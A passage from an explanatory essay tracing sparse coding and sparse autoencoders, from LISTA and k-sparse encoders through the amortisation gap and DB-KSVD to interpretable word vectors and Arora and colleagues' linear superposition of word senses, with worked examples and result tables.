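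Learning helps because the network only has to be accurate on inputs like those it trained on, whereas ISTA has to work for any input. Gregor and LeCun tested the network on 10 × 10 pixel patches, with dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms. The table gives the squared difference from the best code.

| Encoder | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with tanh, as in 2008 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One pass with h | 3.29 | 4.82 |
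| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| FISTA, 1 step | 21 | 22 |

A single round of inhibition roughly halves the error of a one-pass encoder. FISTA needs 18 steps to reach that lower error with 100 atoms, and 35 with 400. The gain for recognition was smaller. Gregor and LeCun also built a learned version of coordinate descent, a search that changes one coefficient at a time. A classifier using its codes for patches of handwritten digits had an error rate of 1.66% without inhibition and 1.42% after ten steps, compared with 1.33% using exact codes.

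### Keeping the k largest

In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed a simpler way to get sparsity. Their k-sparse autoencoder computes W x + b, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, which would shrink the values it keeps towards zero. Makhzani and Frey recommended it for problems too large for conventional sparse coding. Ten years later, Bricken and colleagues gave the same reason, among others, for using an autoencoder.

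OpenAI adopted the rule under the name TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). According to O'Neill and colleagues, its use of k-sparse autoencoders simplified tuning and improved reconstruction at the same sparsity. The paper credited the algorithm to earlier work. Its contribution was to apply the algorithm to GPT-4 activations and at a larger scale, with a dictionary of up to 16 million atoms.

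With the three atoms above, W = Dᵀ, no bias and k = 1, the k-sparse rule encodes (1.2, 1.6) exactly, as 2 times the third atom. For (1, 1), which is the sum of the first two atoms, the dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4. With k = 2, the rule keeps the third atom at 1.4 and one of the others at 1. If that is the first atom, the reconstruction is (1.84, 1.12), which is far from (1, 1), because both units respond to the part of the input that their atoms share and no step subtracts the overlap.

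### The ReLU encoder next to its predecessors

Bricken and colleagues compute the code as

f = ReLU( W (x − b_d) + b_e )

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, b_d is an offset that the decoder adds back at the end, and b_e holds one bias per unit.

| Encoder | Formula | What makes the code sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Kavukcuoglu and colleagues | G tanh(W x + b) | L1 penalty on a separate code near the encoder's output |
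| Gregor and LeCun | h(W x + S f), repeated | Training on sparse codes from a search |
| Ng's lecture notes | logistic(W x + b) | Low target for each unit's average activity |
| Makhzani and Frey | k largest of W x + b | Fixed number of active units |
| Bricken and colleagues | ReLU(W (x − b_d) + b_e) | L1 penalty on the encoder's output |

The 2023 encoder almost exactly matches the first step of ISTA. Starting from f = 0, that step computes h(Dᵀx/L), which equals ReLU(Dᵀx/L − λ/2L) if coefficients cannot be negative. The encoder has a learned matrix in place of Dᵀ/L, a learned bias in place of −λ/2L, and an offset that centres the data. It performs no further iterations, so it has no counterpart to S f, the term through which atoms compete.

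Cunningham and colleagues tied their encoder to the dictionary by setting W = Dᵀ, while Bricken and colleagues trained the two as independent matrices. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that earlier theoretical work on these methods covered only tied autoencoders.

### Where one pass breaks

A tied encoder for the three atoms computes each dot product with x, subtracts a threshold and sets negative results to zero. For x = (1.2, 1.6), the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The lowest threshold that leaves only the third atom on is 1.6, which gives the code (0, 0, 0.4). The right atom is on, but its coefficient is 0.4 instead of the correct 2. With λ = 0.2, the objective is 2.64 for this code and 0.39 for the code the search finds.

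For x = (1, 1) the dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the same encoder returns nothing. Lowering the threshold cannot make it switch on the first two atoms alone. Between 1 and 1.4 it switches on only the third atom, which is the wrong one, and below 1 it switches on all three.

Training can fix some of this. For instance, multiplying the encoder's output by five turns 0.4 into the correct 2. But for an input twice as large, (2.4, 3.2), the third coefficient would then be 12 when it should be 4.

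Even when the encoder is untied from the dictionary, a unit may be unable to detect its atom. Suppose that only one atom is ever present at a time, at any strength. The third unit has to stay off for every multiple of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so neither its bias nor either of its two weights can be positive. It therefore also stays off for every multiple of (0.6, 0.8), the atom it is supposed to detect. A search can still identify this atom by picking the one with the largest dot product with the input.

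O'Neill and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call the difference between an encoder's code and the best available one the amortisation gap, and show that a ReLU encoder with one layer must have such a gap whenever there are more atoms than dimensions and two or more atoms can be active together. The argument, leaving out biases, goes as follows:

1. When atom j is present alone, unit i has to stay off, so its input before the ReLU must be zero or negative.
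2. When atoms i and j are both present, unit i has to return the same value as for atom i alone. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so the contributions of the two atoms add up, and the contribution of atom j must be exactly zero.
3. This holds for every pair, so each unit responds to its own atom and to no other. With N atoms, that requires N independent responses.
4. All the responses are linear functions of a vector with fewer than N numbers, so they cannot be independent.

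The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible sparse code and doesn't quantify the gap on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues point out that earlier work found one-pass encoders that succeed with high probability when the codes are random and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

### How large the gap is in practice

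To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated vectors of 8 numbers, each combining three of 16 known atoms. They scored each method by the correlation between its coefficients and the true ones. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding with an iterative search scored over 10% higher than the autoencoder. It also recovered the atoms better, by a similar margin. But the training set contained only 1,024 vectors, which is very little for an encoder, because it has to learn a general rule that sparse coding doesn't need.

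In another test, they trained the encoders on the true codes, so a lack of data about the codes was no longer the obstacle. An encoder with an additional hidden layer still beat the one-pass encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 500,000 vectors.

The results were different on a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms each on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. To measure how interpretable the atoms were, they had GPT-4o describe 500 atoms per method from examples, then had a second copy of GPT-4o use each description to predict which new texts would activate the atom. They scored the predictions with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of actual activations that GPT-4o predicted.

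| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Average active atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative search, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

Adding a layer to the encoder improved results a lot, but a full search did no better than one pass. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the search's result to poor tuning and say they can't yet explain why the extra layer helped so much.

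### Two reasons for a weak method

Bricken and colleagues called their sparse autoencoder a "weak dictionary learning algorithm". They had first tried several classic methods and found that standard dictionary learning had serious problems with overfitting. They say they chose the autoencoder because it scales easily to very large datasets, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model cannot access. Exact recovery of sparse codes is NP-hard, and a transformer is certainly not solving NP-hard problems between two layers. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a transformer's MLP layers (which multiply by a matrix, apply a simple function and multiply again), so it should be about as good as they are at picking out features.

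The worry is reasonable, but NP-hardness supports it less than it seems to, because practical algorithms do not solve the exact problem either. They minimise an L1 penalty or choose atoms greedily, which takes modest computation. The worry therefore depends on whether later layers could do something like a few steps of ISTA. O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction to one pass is too strict, because many rounds of attention and MLP layers produce the activations.

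They also say that their GPT-2 results refute the assumption that interpretability requires simple encoders. That may be right, but it does not address the concern of Bricken and colleagues, which was whether the model uses a feature. A feature can be easy for GPT-4o to describe even if GPT-2 does not use it. Settling this would require changing the features that only a strong encoder finds and checking whether the output of GPT-2 changes as predicted.

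### Classical algorithms return

Scale is now a weaker argument against iterative methods such as K-SVD, which updates one atom at a time. Earlier versions of K-SVD handled hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of vectors. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts the algorithm to transformer activations by processing the data in batches, updating many atoms in parallel and computing the dot products between atoms only once per batch. It learned 4,096 atoms in about 8 minutes from 2.6 million vectors of 2,304 numbers each, taken from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model by Google. Valentin and colleagues estimate that the original algorithm would take over 30 days.

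To find the codes, they use matching pursuit, a greedy search that repeatedly chooses the atom with the largest dot product with the vector and subtracts that atom's contribution. For (1, 1) and the three atoms above, it first takes 1.4 times the third atom, which leaves (0.16, −0.12), and then 0.16 times the first. The result is close to (1, 1) but uses a wrong atom, as the L1 solution does. Matching-pursuit autoencoders build the same loop into the encoder, so each choice depends on what remains after subtracting the previous atoms' contributions.

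Valentin and colleagues compared their DB-KSVD dictionaries with autoencoders on six measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. With 4,096 atoms on Gemma, DB-KSVD beat the 2023 ReLU autoencoder on everything except automated interpretability and one setting of a test in which a classifier recognises a concept from very few coefficients. It performed about as well as newer autoencoders, except again on interpretability. Many of its atoms overlapped strongly and some were nearly identical, which may be why they were harder to interpret. On vectors from an image model, DINOv2-B, it scored slightly higher on reconstruction (0.817 against 0.794) and interpretability (0.802 against 0.797), but lower on recognising concepts (0.893 against 0.932).

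Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms reach similar scores because both are close to the theoretical limit. The measures may instead be too blunt to tell good dictionaries apart, as the results for transformers with random weights suggested. Bricken and colleagues used about 3,000 times as many vectors and judged by eye that more data made the features sharper, whereas Valentin and colleagues saw no further improvement in their own indicators beyond 2.6 million vectors. Billions of vectors may be unnecessary for a dictionary of this size, but the comparison provides little evidence about dictionaries with millions of atoms.

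*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* gave Claude Opus 4.6 a synthetic benchmark with about 16,000 known features and let it run experiments on its own. The best existing autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting the features, and a classifier trained with the right answers had 0.97. Claude found Gregor and LeCun's LISTA paper and added one round of correction to the encoder. The modified encoder encodes the vector, subtracts the reconstruction, encodes the remainder, and adds 0.3 times the result before choosing the active atoms again. Together with four other changes, some of which the author had suggested, this raised the score to 0.97.

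Stronger versions of the autoencoder, with more than three rounds or with separately learned matrices for each round, explained more of the variance but followed the true features less well. This is evidence for caution about strong encoders. The cause has to be overfitting, rather than the encoder finding features that a language model cannot use, because the benchmark contains no language model. Bricken and colleagues had also run into overfitting with classic methods.

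The gains have not clearly carried over to real language models. A correction of 0.3 seemed to break the autoencoders, and the author could not distinguish the effect of smaller corrections from noise. Properly testing one change can cost over $1,000 in computing. One commenter warned that an AI system trying so many ideas against a single benchmark will find some improvements by chance. The author had never heard of LISTA before Claude found it, "although I really should have". The same commenter recalled that researchers were already using such algorithms, including FISTA, on language models in 2024.

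## Sparse and interpretable word vectors, 2012 to 2019

Linguists mostly describe word meaning with categories and relations. For example, a spaniel is a kind of dog, and "sofa" means much the same as "couch". Word embeddings don't explicitly contain such categories or relations.

Researchers had practical reasons to want readable dimensions. In 2015 most language software still used sparse, discrete features, which let engineers trace errors to their causes. Subramanian and colleagues add that a classifier typically gives each dimension a weight, so its largest weights explain a decision only if people know what the dimensions stand for.

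Subramanian and colleagues draw on psychology to conclude that a readable code should be sparse and have no negative coefficients. When psychologists ask people to list the properties of something, people name a few that it has. A description of Pittsburgh might mention erratic weather and large bridges, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

### The word intrusion test

Most of these researchers measured readability with a test from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009). The test was designed for topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents and represent each theme as a list of words with probabilities. Judges saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that didn't belong, and tried to pick it out. Most people can find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they have to guess in "car, teacher, platypus,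 agile, blue, Zaire".

Murphy and colleagues used the test on word vectors in 2012. Faruqui and colleagues ran it as follows, and later groups made only small changes:

1. Choose one dimension and rank the vocabulary by its values on that dimension.
2. Take the top four words.
3. Add an intruder from the bottom half of the ranking. It must also be in the top 10% on some other dimension, so that judges can't spot it just because it is a rare word.
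4. Shuffle the five words and ask several people which one does not belong.
5. Count the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 20%.

One of their items was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder.

The test covers only the top of each ranking, so a dimension can pass even if it is also active on hundreds of words that don't fit. A single stray word among the top words can also make an otherwise coherent dimension fail. One of Chang and colleagues' topics had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words, and seven of eight judges picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder. The study's main finding was that topic models that predicted unseen text better often had less coherent topics, so a good fit to the data can't replace human judgments.

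### Factorising counts and embeddings

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell's method, non-negative sparse embedding, starts with a vector for each word, based on counts of how often it occurs near other words. It minimises the usual squared error plus L1 penalty, with non-negative coefficients and atoms of length one or less. The 2023 autoencoders have the same objective, except that they include an offset. But non-negative sparse embedding compressed its input, because each word's code was much shorter than its row of counts.

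Faruqui and colleagues took finished embeddings as input and made them longer. They used the same squared error and L1 penalty, plus a small penalty on the size of the atoms. The 300-number vectors from GloVe and word2vec became codes of 3,000 numbers, and two shorter kinds of embedding grew by factors of 10 and 20. They required non-negative coefficients only in a second version, in which they then replaced every non-zero coefficient with 1, although later papers describe the method as non-negative.

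The chosen settings made at least 90% of the coefficients zero. For GloVe, 91% were zero, which left about 270 nonzero coefficients per word, nearly as many as the 300 numbers in the original vector.

The dimensions became more readable. Three judges found the intruder word 57% of the time for the dense vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. These figures are accuracies, although the paper's text calls them agreement between judges. Agreement rose from 70% to 77%.

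Faruqui and colleagues tested the vectors' usefulness mostly by training simple classifiers, for instance to tell positive from negative film reviews or to sort questions by the type of answer they need. The input for each text was the average of its word vectors. Over seven tasks and four kinds of embedding, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2, and the binary version did slightly better. The gain was 6.7 points for embeddings trained on multilingual text but only 1.4 for word2vec. The new vectors' greater length may explain part of the gain, because a linear classifier can draw finer distinctions with 3,000 inputs than with 300. Their comparison with two other transformations doesn't test this, because both kept the original length.

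### A sparse autoencoder for word vectors

SPINE, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, replaced the search for each code with an encoder. It computes W x + b, sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and passes the result to a linear decoder. The input was 15,000 GloVe or word2vec vectors of 300 numbers, with some random noise added, and the code had 1,000 units. Subramanian and colleagues call it a k-sparse autoencoder, but it does not keep the k largest values. It builds on the average-activity penalty in Ng's lecture notes. The loss is the average over all words of

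‖x − x̂‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

plus Σᵢ max(0, ρ̂ᵢ − 0.15)², where x̂ is the reconstruction and ρ̂ᵢ is the average activity of unit i over the vocabulary.

The term with ρ̂ᵢ penalises units whose average activity is above 0.15. This is not enough to make a code sparse, since a unit can meet the target by being slightly active on every word. The term fᵢ(1 − fᵢ), which was new, discourages this. For example, a unit with the value 0.5 on four words has the same average as a unit with 1 on two of them and 0 on the others, but the new term is 0.25 per word for the first unit and 0 for the second. At a similar reconstruction error, it made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec.

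Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but to get equally coherent dimensions they had to make it so strong that reconstruction got worse. They explain that the L1 penalty depends on total activity, not on how that activity is spread over the units. If one unit is on for every word and another is never on, the penalty is the same as if each were on for half the words. The dead units in Bricken and colleagues' L1 autoencoder fit this explanation.

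The table shows how often a majority of three judges found the intruder.

| Vectors | From GloVe | From word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original dense vectors | 23% | 26% |
| Faruqui and colleagues' method | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

The dense vectors score little better than guessing, so SPINE's result is impressive, but the comparison with Faruqui and colleagues' method is less fair than it looks. In Faruqui and colleagues' own test, their vectors scored 71% and the dense vectors scored 57%, so that test must have been easier. This may be partly because they tested the dimensions with the highest variance, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random. Subramanian and colleagues also tuned SPINE with an automatic coherence score that tracks human judgments, whereas they ran Faruqui and colleagues' method with settings tuned for word similarity and an output a third of its usual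 length for these dense vectors. The table is therefore good evidence that SPINE's dimensions are readable, but weak evidence that an autoencoder beats sparse coding.

Subramanian and colleagues also state that their SPINE vectors outperform popular embeddings on a range of tasks. SPINE did better than the original GloVe vectors on six of seven tasks, but better than word2vec on only three. In *Word2Sense*, Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya (2019) ran SPINE on their own word2vec vectors, and it did worse than the originals on five of six tasks.

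With 500 units the dimensions were less coherent, and with 2,000 or more they were more coherent but much less useful for other tasks.

### Senses as topics

Panigrahi and colleagues returned to co-occurrence counts. Their method, Word2Sense, is a topic model that treats each word as a document made up of all the words found within five positions of it. Each topic serves as a sense, which is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and each word is represented as a probability distribution over senses. The objective therefore differs from those above. It is to find the distributions that are most probable given the counts, without a squared error or L1 penalty. The coefficients cannot be negative because they are probabilities, and a prior favours few senses per word.

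The program learned 3,000 senses from counts covering 255,434 words, and merging near-duplicates left about 2,250. Each word keeps at most its 75 largest coefficients. The dictionary is much smaller than the rows of counts, but the codes are longer than ordinary embeddings. The word "cell" gets separate senses for biology, spreadsheets, prisons, batteries and mobile phones.

Judges found the intruder on 75.3% of Word2Sense's dimensions, against 74.8% of SPINE's. Panigrahi and colleagues took the SPINE figure from the earlier paper, which used different judges, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Their scoring was slightly stricter, though, because they counted a failure when all three judges disagreed, whereas Subramanian and colleagues picked one of the three answers at random. Word2Sense beat word2vec on five of the six classification tasks, mostly by less than a point, but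 by more on two of the news tasks.

### Adding and subtracting factors

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, returned to applying sparse coding to already trained embeddings, using FISTA to search for the codes. Olshausen was a co-author, and the algorithm has the same two loops as the 1996 one. It minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative coefficients, and learns 1,000 atoms for vectors of 300 numbers.

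Zhang and colleagues called the atoms "word factors" and named each one after the words on which it was most active, such as "medical", "superlative" or "female". They could not identify the meaning of just under 10% of the factors. They ran no intrusion test, so the names rest on their own judgment. The "apple" example that Yun and colleagues used in 2021 first appeared in this paper.

Some factors reflected quirks of the training data or the embedding method. In GloVe vectors trained on web pages, "king" had a strong "bedding" factor, because "king" is also a size of bed. The factor was missing from vectors trained only on Wikipedia. In fastText, which builds word vectors partly from letter sequences, "sing" was unusually high on a factor for words ending in "-ing".

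They also edited vectors. They added four times a factor to a word's vector, or subtracted it, and looked up the nearest word:

- "king" + "female" gave "queen"
- "hospital" + "vehicle" gave "ambulance"
- "kindle" − "book" gave "ipad"

The paper lists eight such examples and does not report how often the edits failed. In one odd example, adding a "negative prefix" factor to "unwise" gave "prudent".

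A larger test used analogies. The usual way to complete "husband is to wife as policeman is to ..." is to compute wife − husband + policeman and take the nearest word, which in one case was "policemen". Zhang and colleagues also required the answer to be more active on the relevant group of factors, here "female", than the male words in the same set of questions. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.0% for GloVe and by 1.4 to 3.9 points for three other embeddings. The comparison favours their method, since plain arithmetic uses no information from the other questions in the set.

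### Why classifiers gained and analogies suffered

Zhang and colleagues used factors to filter answers they had found with dense vectors. Doing the arithmetic on the sparse codes themselves lowers accuracy. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) measured 88% accuracy for dense fastText vectors and 65% for codes made with Faruqui and colleagues' method.

Templeton's method used 3,000 word vectors as atoms, so that each dimension came with a label, and added a few atoms for grammatical properties. The code for "carbon", for example, began with 0.79 times "nitrogen". With about 127 active coefficients per word, the codes scored only 50% on analogies, but dense vectors rebuilt from them scored 83%. The codes therefore still contained most of the information, and the low score came from comparing them directly.

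The three atoms from the earlier sections, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), show how this can happen. The vectors (1.2, 1.6) and (0, 1.6) point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8. The sparse code for (1.2, 1.6) uses only the third atom, with a coefficient of 2, and the code for (0, 1.6) uses only the second, with a coefficient of 1.6. The codes share no active atom, so their cosine is 0, and two similar words can look unrelated when atoms overlap in this way.

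A classifier doesn't have this problem, because it learns a separate weight for each atom. On film reviews, Templeton's codes raised accuracy from 85.4% to 87.5%. Likewise, SPINE's codes helped on most classification tasks with GloVe but were worse than both kinds of dense vector at predicting which words people consider similar.

Templeton was later the second author of Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Word Equations* discusses Faruqui and colleagues, SPINE, Word2Sense, and Zhang and colleagues, so at least one member of the Anthropic team knew this literature well.

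### Next to the autoencoders of 2023

In 2017, SPINE already had most of the parts of the later method: a one-pass encoder, a linear decoder, more units than input dimensions, non-negative codes, and input vectors from a trained model that it left unchanged. The papers of 2022 and 2023 can therefore be credited with the first sparse autoencoder on a language model's vectors only if word2vec and GloVe don't count as language models. There are reasonable arguments for excluding them.

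The dictionaries for already trained embeddings had 3 to 20 times as many atoms as input dimensions, compared with up to 256 times for Bricken and colleagues. Working on already trained vectors had the same appeal in both periods. Subramanian and colleagues point out that it works with any embedding and doesn't require access to the huge training corpus.

Human tests of interpretability also carried over, though language models now do much of the judging. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain neurons in 2023, and other researchers applied similar techniques to autoencoders, according to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) brings back the intrusion test, citing Chang and colleagues, and gives a language model four passages that activate a unit and one that does not. The test uses whole passages because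 many units respond to several tokens in a context. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same format, with a 20% chance level, for a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules.

The biggest difference is that a word embedding stays the same wherever the word occurs. Word2Sense partly overcame this with an extension that infers which of a word's senses fit the surrounding words, which raised the correlation with human ratings of similarity in context from 0.644 to 0.670. But the extension relies on corpus statistics, whereas a transformer computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. Embeddings also have no layers, so these researchers could not study how a network builds one feature from others.

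These researchers also did not test whether a network uses the atoms. Better classification shows only that the codes are convenient input for a newly trained classifier. Zhang and colleagues changed vectors and looked at the neighbouring words, but did not run a network on the changed vectors. Templeton came closer by training classifiers on the rebuilt vectors, which lowered accuracy on question types from 84.2% to 81.4%. Because the classifiers were new, the test did not show what an existing network relied on. Interpretability researchers now run a similar test by putting an autoencoder's reconstruction back into an existing language model and measuring how much the model's performance drops.

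Subramanian and colleagues planned to study sparsity at several hidden layers of larger networks. Zhang and colleagues named the lack of context as a limitation of their work and mentioned, in one sentence, preliminary results showing that the method also worked on transformers. That sentence may be why Klindt and colleagues credited them with decomposing vectors from models like BERT.

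## Word senses as a linear superposition

A word embedding gives "tie" a single vector, although the word can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. In January 2016, Arora and colleagues at Princeton proposed that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the separate senses, and they used sparse coding to recover those senses. They credit Faruqui and colleagues with applying sparse coding to embeddings earlier, though not to ambiguous words. They present their clear interpretation of the atoms, and the use of atoms to find senses, as new.

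Arora and colleagues stated their claim more cautiously in the 2018 journal version. The 2016 abstract states that sparse coding can recover the senses, while the journal version states that it can recover vectors that "approximately capture" them. The theory and most of the tests also changed between the two versions.

### The linearity assertion

Suppose that someone went through a large collection of text and relabelled every "tie" as tie1, tie2 or tie3, according to its meaning, and then trained a vector for each label. The linearity assertion is that

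v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie1) + α₂ v(tie2) + α₃ v(tie3) + …

where the weights α are not negative. This is surprising because embedding programs solve complicated nonlinear optimisation problems, and nothing in them explicitly adds up senses.

Labelling a whole corpus by hand would take too much work, so in 2016 Arora and colleagues created ambiguity artificially. For each of 100 random word pairs, they replaced every occurrence of either word with the same new token, then trained a vector for that token while keeping all other word vectors unchanged. The new vector always lay close to the plane spanned by the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1, while the rarer word's weight tended to fall as the logarithm of the frequency ratio rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

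### A model of how text comes about

The explanation builds on a simple model of text that Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, had developed to explain why word embeddings work. In the model, a discourse vector c represents what the text is about at a given moment. It drifts slowly, so neighbouring words come from nearly the same c. Each word w has a fixed vector v(w), and its probability of appearing is proportional to

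exp( c · v(w) )

For example, if the dot product is 3 for "trousers" and 1 for "goalless", then "trousers" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to appear as "goalless".

From these assumptions they derived a formula for how often two words occur together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of how many times more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. In the model, the PMI of two words is approximately the dot product of their vectors divided by the number of dimensions. This helps justify older methods that computed word vectors directly from PMI tables, as well as word2vec and GloVe. However, the formula's error can be about as large as the PMI itself.

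The 2018 paper changes the model slightly by giving each short window of n words a single discourse vector, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ.

### From contexts to a weighted sum

By Theorem 1, a word's vector v(w) is a linear function of the word's average context, given by a matrix A that is the same for every word. The average context comes from averaging the word vectors within each window that contains the word, then averaging the results over all those windows.

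The proof compares two ways to estimate the discourse vector, where I is the identity matrix:

1. If we know only that the window contains w, the expected discourse vector is (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v(w).
2. If we know all n words in the window, it is (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors.
3. Averaging the second estimate over all windows that contain w has to give the first.
4. Solving for v(w) gives A = n (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

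In the simplest case, Σ is the identity matrix. With windows of ten words, A then just multiplies by 10 × 3/21, so the word's vector is about 1.43 times its average context vector.

Theorem 2 follows almost immediately. Suppose "tie" occurs 400 times, 300 times as clothing and 100 times as a drawn match. Its average context is then three quarters of the average clothing context plus one quarter of the average match context. Since A is linear, the same proportions carry over to the vectors:

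v(tie) ≈ 0.75 v(clothing) + 0.25 v(match)

If the vectors for the clothing and match senses of "tie" are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the vector for the word is (3, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the clothing sense and 0.32 with the match sense.

Theorem 1 assumes that the probability of each word is an exponential function of c · v(w). The probability of a word with two senses is a sum of two exponentials, and no single vector can reproduce that sum for every c. A corpus with ambiguous words therefore doesn't strictly fit the model, so the theorem can only be an approximation.

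The weights also differ from those in the 2016 formula, which gives the more common sense a weight of 1 and the rarer one a weight of 1 − c log r, where r is the frequency ratio and c is now a constant. Arora put c at about 0.5, using base-10 logarithms. If one sense is 3 times as common as the other, the rarer sense has about 76% of the weight of the more common one, compared with 33% under Theorem 2. If it is 50 times as common, the figures are 15% and 2%. A sense with 2% of the weight would be very hard to distinguish from noise, which is why Arora and colleagues welcomed the logarithm in 2016. The 2018 paper treats the weights as proportional to usage and mentions that this ignores smaller logarithmic terms.

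### Recovering the senses

Infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to (3, 1), so knowing that it is a sum of sense vectors isn't enough to identify them. Arora and colleagues solved this problem by looking at many words together. If "tie" has a clothing sense, it should share a component with "blouse" and "trousers".

In the model, each sense of a word belongs to a discourse in which the word is likely to appear with that meaning. A word is likely in a discourse if its vector has a large dot product with the discourse vector, so a "clothing" discourse vector can stand in for the clothing sense of "tie". The task is then to find a limited set of discourse vectors from which all the word vectors can be built:

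v(w) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ + noise, with at most five nonzero fⱼ

They call the vectors dⱼ atoms of discourse. The problem is ordinary sparse coding, with a fixed limit on active atoms instead of an L1 penalty, and they solved it with K-SVD. The input was word vectors for about 60,000 words, each with 300 dimensions, trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The dictionary had about 2,000 atoms, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. Each word uses at most five atoms, so an atom contributes to at most 150 words on average.

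The algorithm found these five atoms for "tie":

| Some of the words nearest to the atom | Likely sense |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Clothing |
| season, teams, winning | Sports competition |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring | Fastening, perhaps |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | None |

Two of the atoms cover much the same sense, and the last is a mistake. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. They tried varying the number of atoms, for instance with a word's frequency, but five for every word worked just as well. The active atoms tend to be quite different from each other, so their squared coefficients add up to at most about the squared length of the word's vector. With more atoms, some coefficients have to be so small that they can't be distinguished from noise.

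Arora and colleagues chose the dictionary's size by running K-SVD several times from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close match in another, and pooling the atoms from two runs and merging the duplicates still left about 2,000. This is good evidence that the atoms reflect something in the word vectors, because arbitrary atoms would differ from run to run, but it doesn't show that the atoms correspond to meanings. About 100 atoms either were used to represent a very large number of words or had no words close to them, and Arora and colleagues discarded these as meaningless. They suspect that such atoms capture patterns that the model can't account for, such as those due to grammar and very common words.

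Almost all the coefficients came out positive, although nothing required this. They suggest this is because what a text is about explains a word's appearance better than what the text is not about. SPINE's encoder, by contrast, rules out negative coefficients.

In the 2016 version, they also applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each atom with at most two of 200 "meta-atoms". The atom for biochemistry was approximately a combination of the meta-atoms for biology and chemistry.

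### Testing the sum

In their 2018 paper, Arora and colleagues repeated the merging experiment on a larger scale and compared each merged word's vector with the one that Theorem 2 predicts. With few merged pairs, the cosine between the two was as high as 0.9. When they merged 30,000 pairs, replacing about 90% of the vocabulary, it stayed above 0.7. Two unrelated vectors of 300 numbers typically have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero. The result is impressive because the theory assumes that most of a word's neighbours are ordinary words, which was no longer true after so many merges. In a variant with word2vec, they retrained all the vectors from scratch and aligned them with the old ones, and the cosines were between 0.86 and 0.92.

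These numbers strongly support the claim that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, but they are weaker evidence about the weights. For two perpendicular sense vectors of equal length and a frequency ratio of 3 to 1, the sums with the 2016 and 2018 weights have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, so a cosine of 0.9 isn't enough to determine which formula is right.

Merged words are also artificial, since the senses of a real word are often related. To test real words, they used WordNet, a large handmade database that lists each word's senses with definitions and example sentences. They computed a vector for each sense from its definition and examples, then measured how close the word's own vector came to the space spanned by its sense vectors. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for word2vec and 0.76 for their own embeddings. A random vector would score about 0.1 against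 three random sense vectors. However, a word whose vector reflected only its most common sense would also score high, so this test is weaker evidence than the one with merged words.

### Testing the recovered senses

One task in SemEval 2010, a competition for language software, was to take about 40 short texts that use the same ambiguous word and group them by sense. Arora and colleagues estimated how probable each of the word's atoms was in each text. They used these probabilities as weights to sum the atoms into a separate vector for the word in each text, then clustered the vectors. They compared the results with those of three earlier methods, by Huang and colleagues, Neelakantan and colleagues, and Mu and colleagues. The two standard scores are the V-measure, which tends to favour many clusters, and the F-score, which tends to favour few.

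| Method | V-measure | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10.6 | 38.1 |
| Neelakantan and colleagues | 9.0 | 47.3 |
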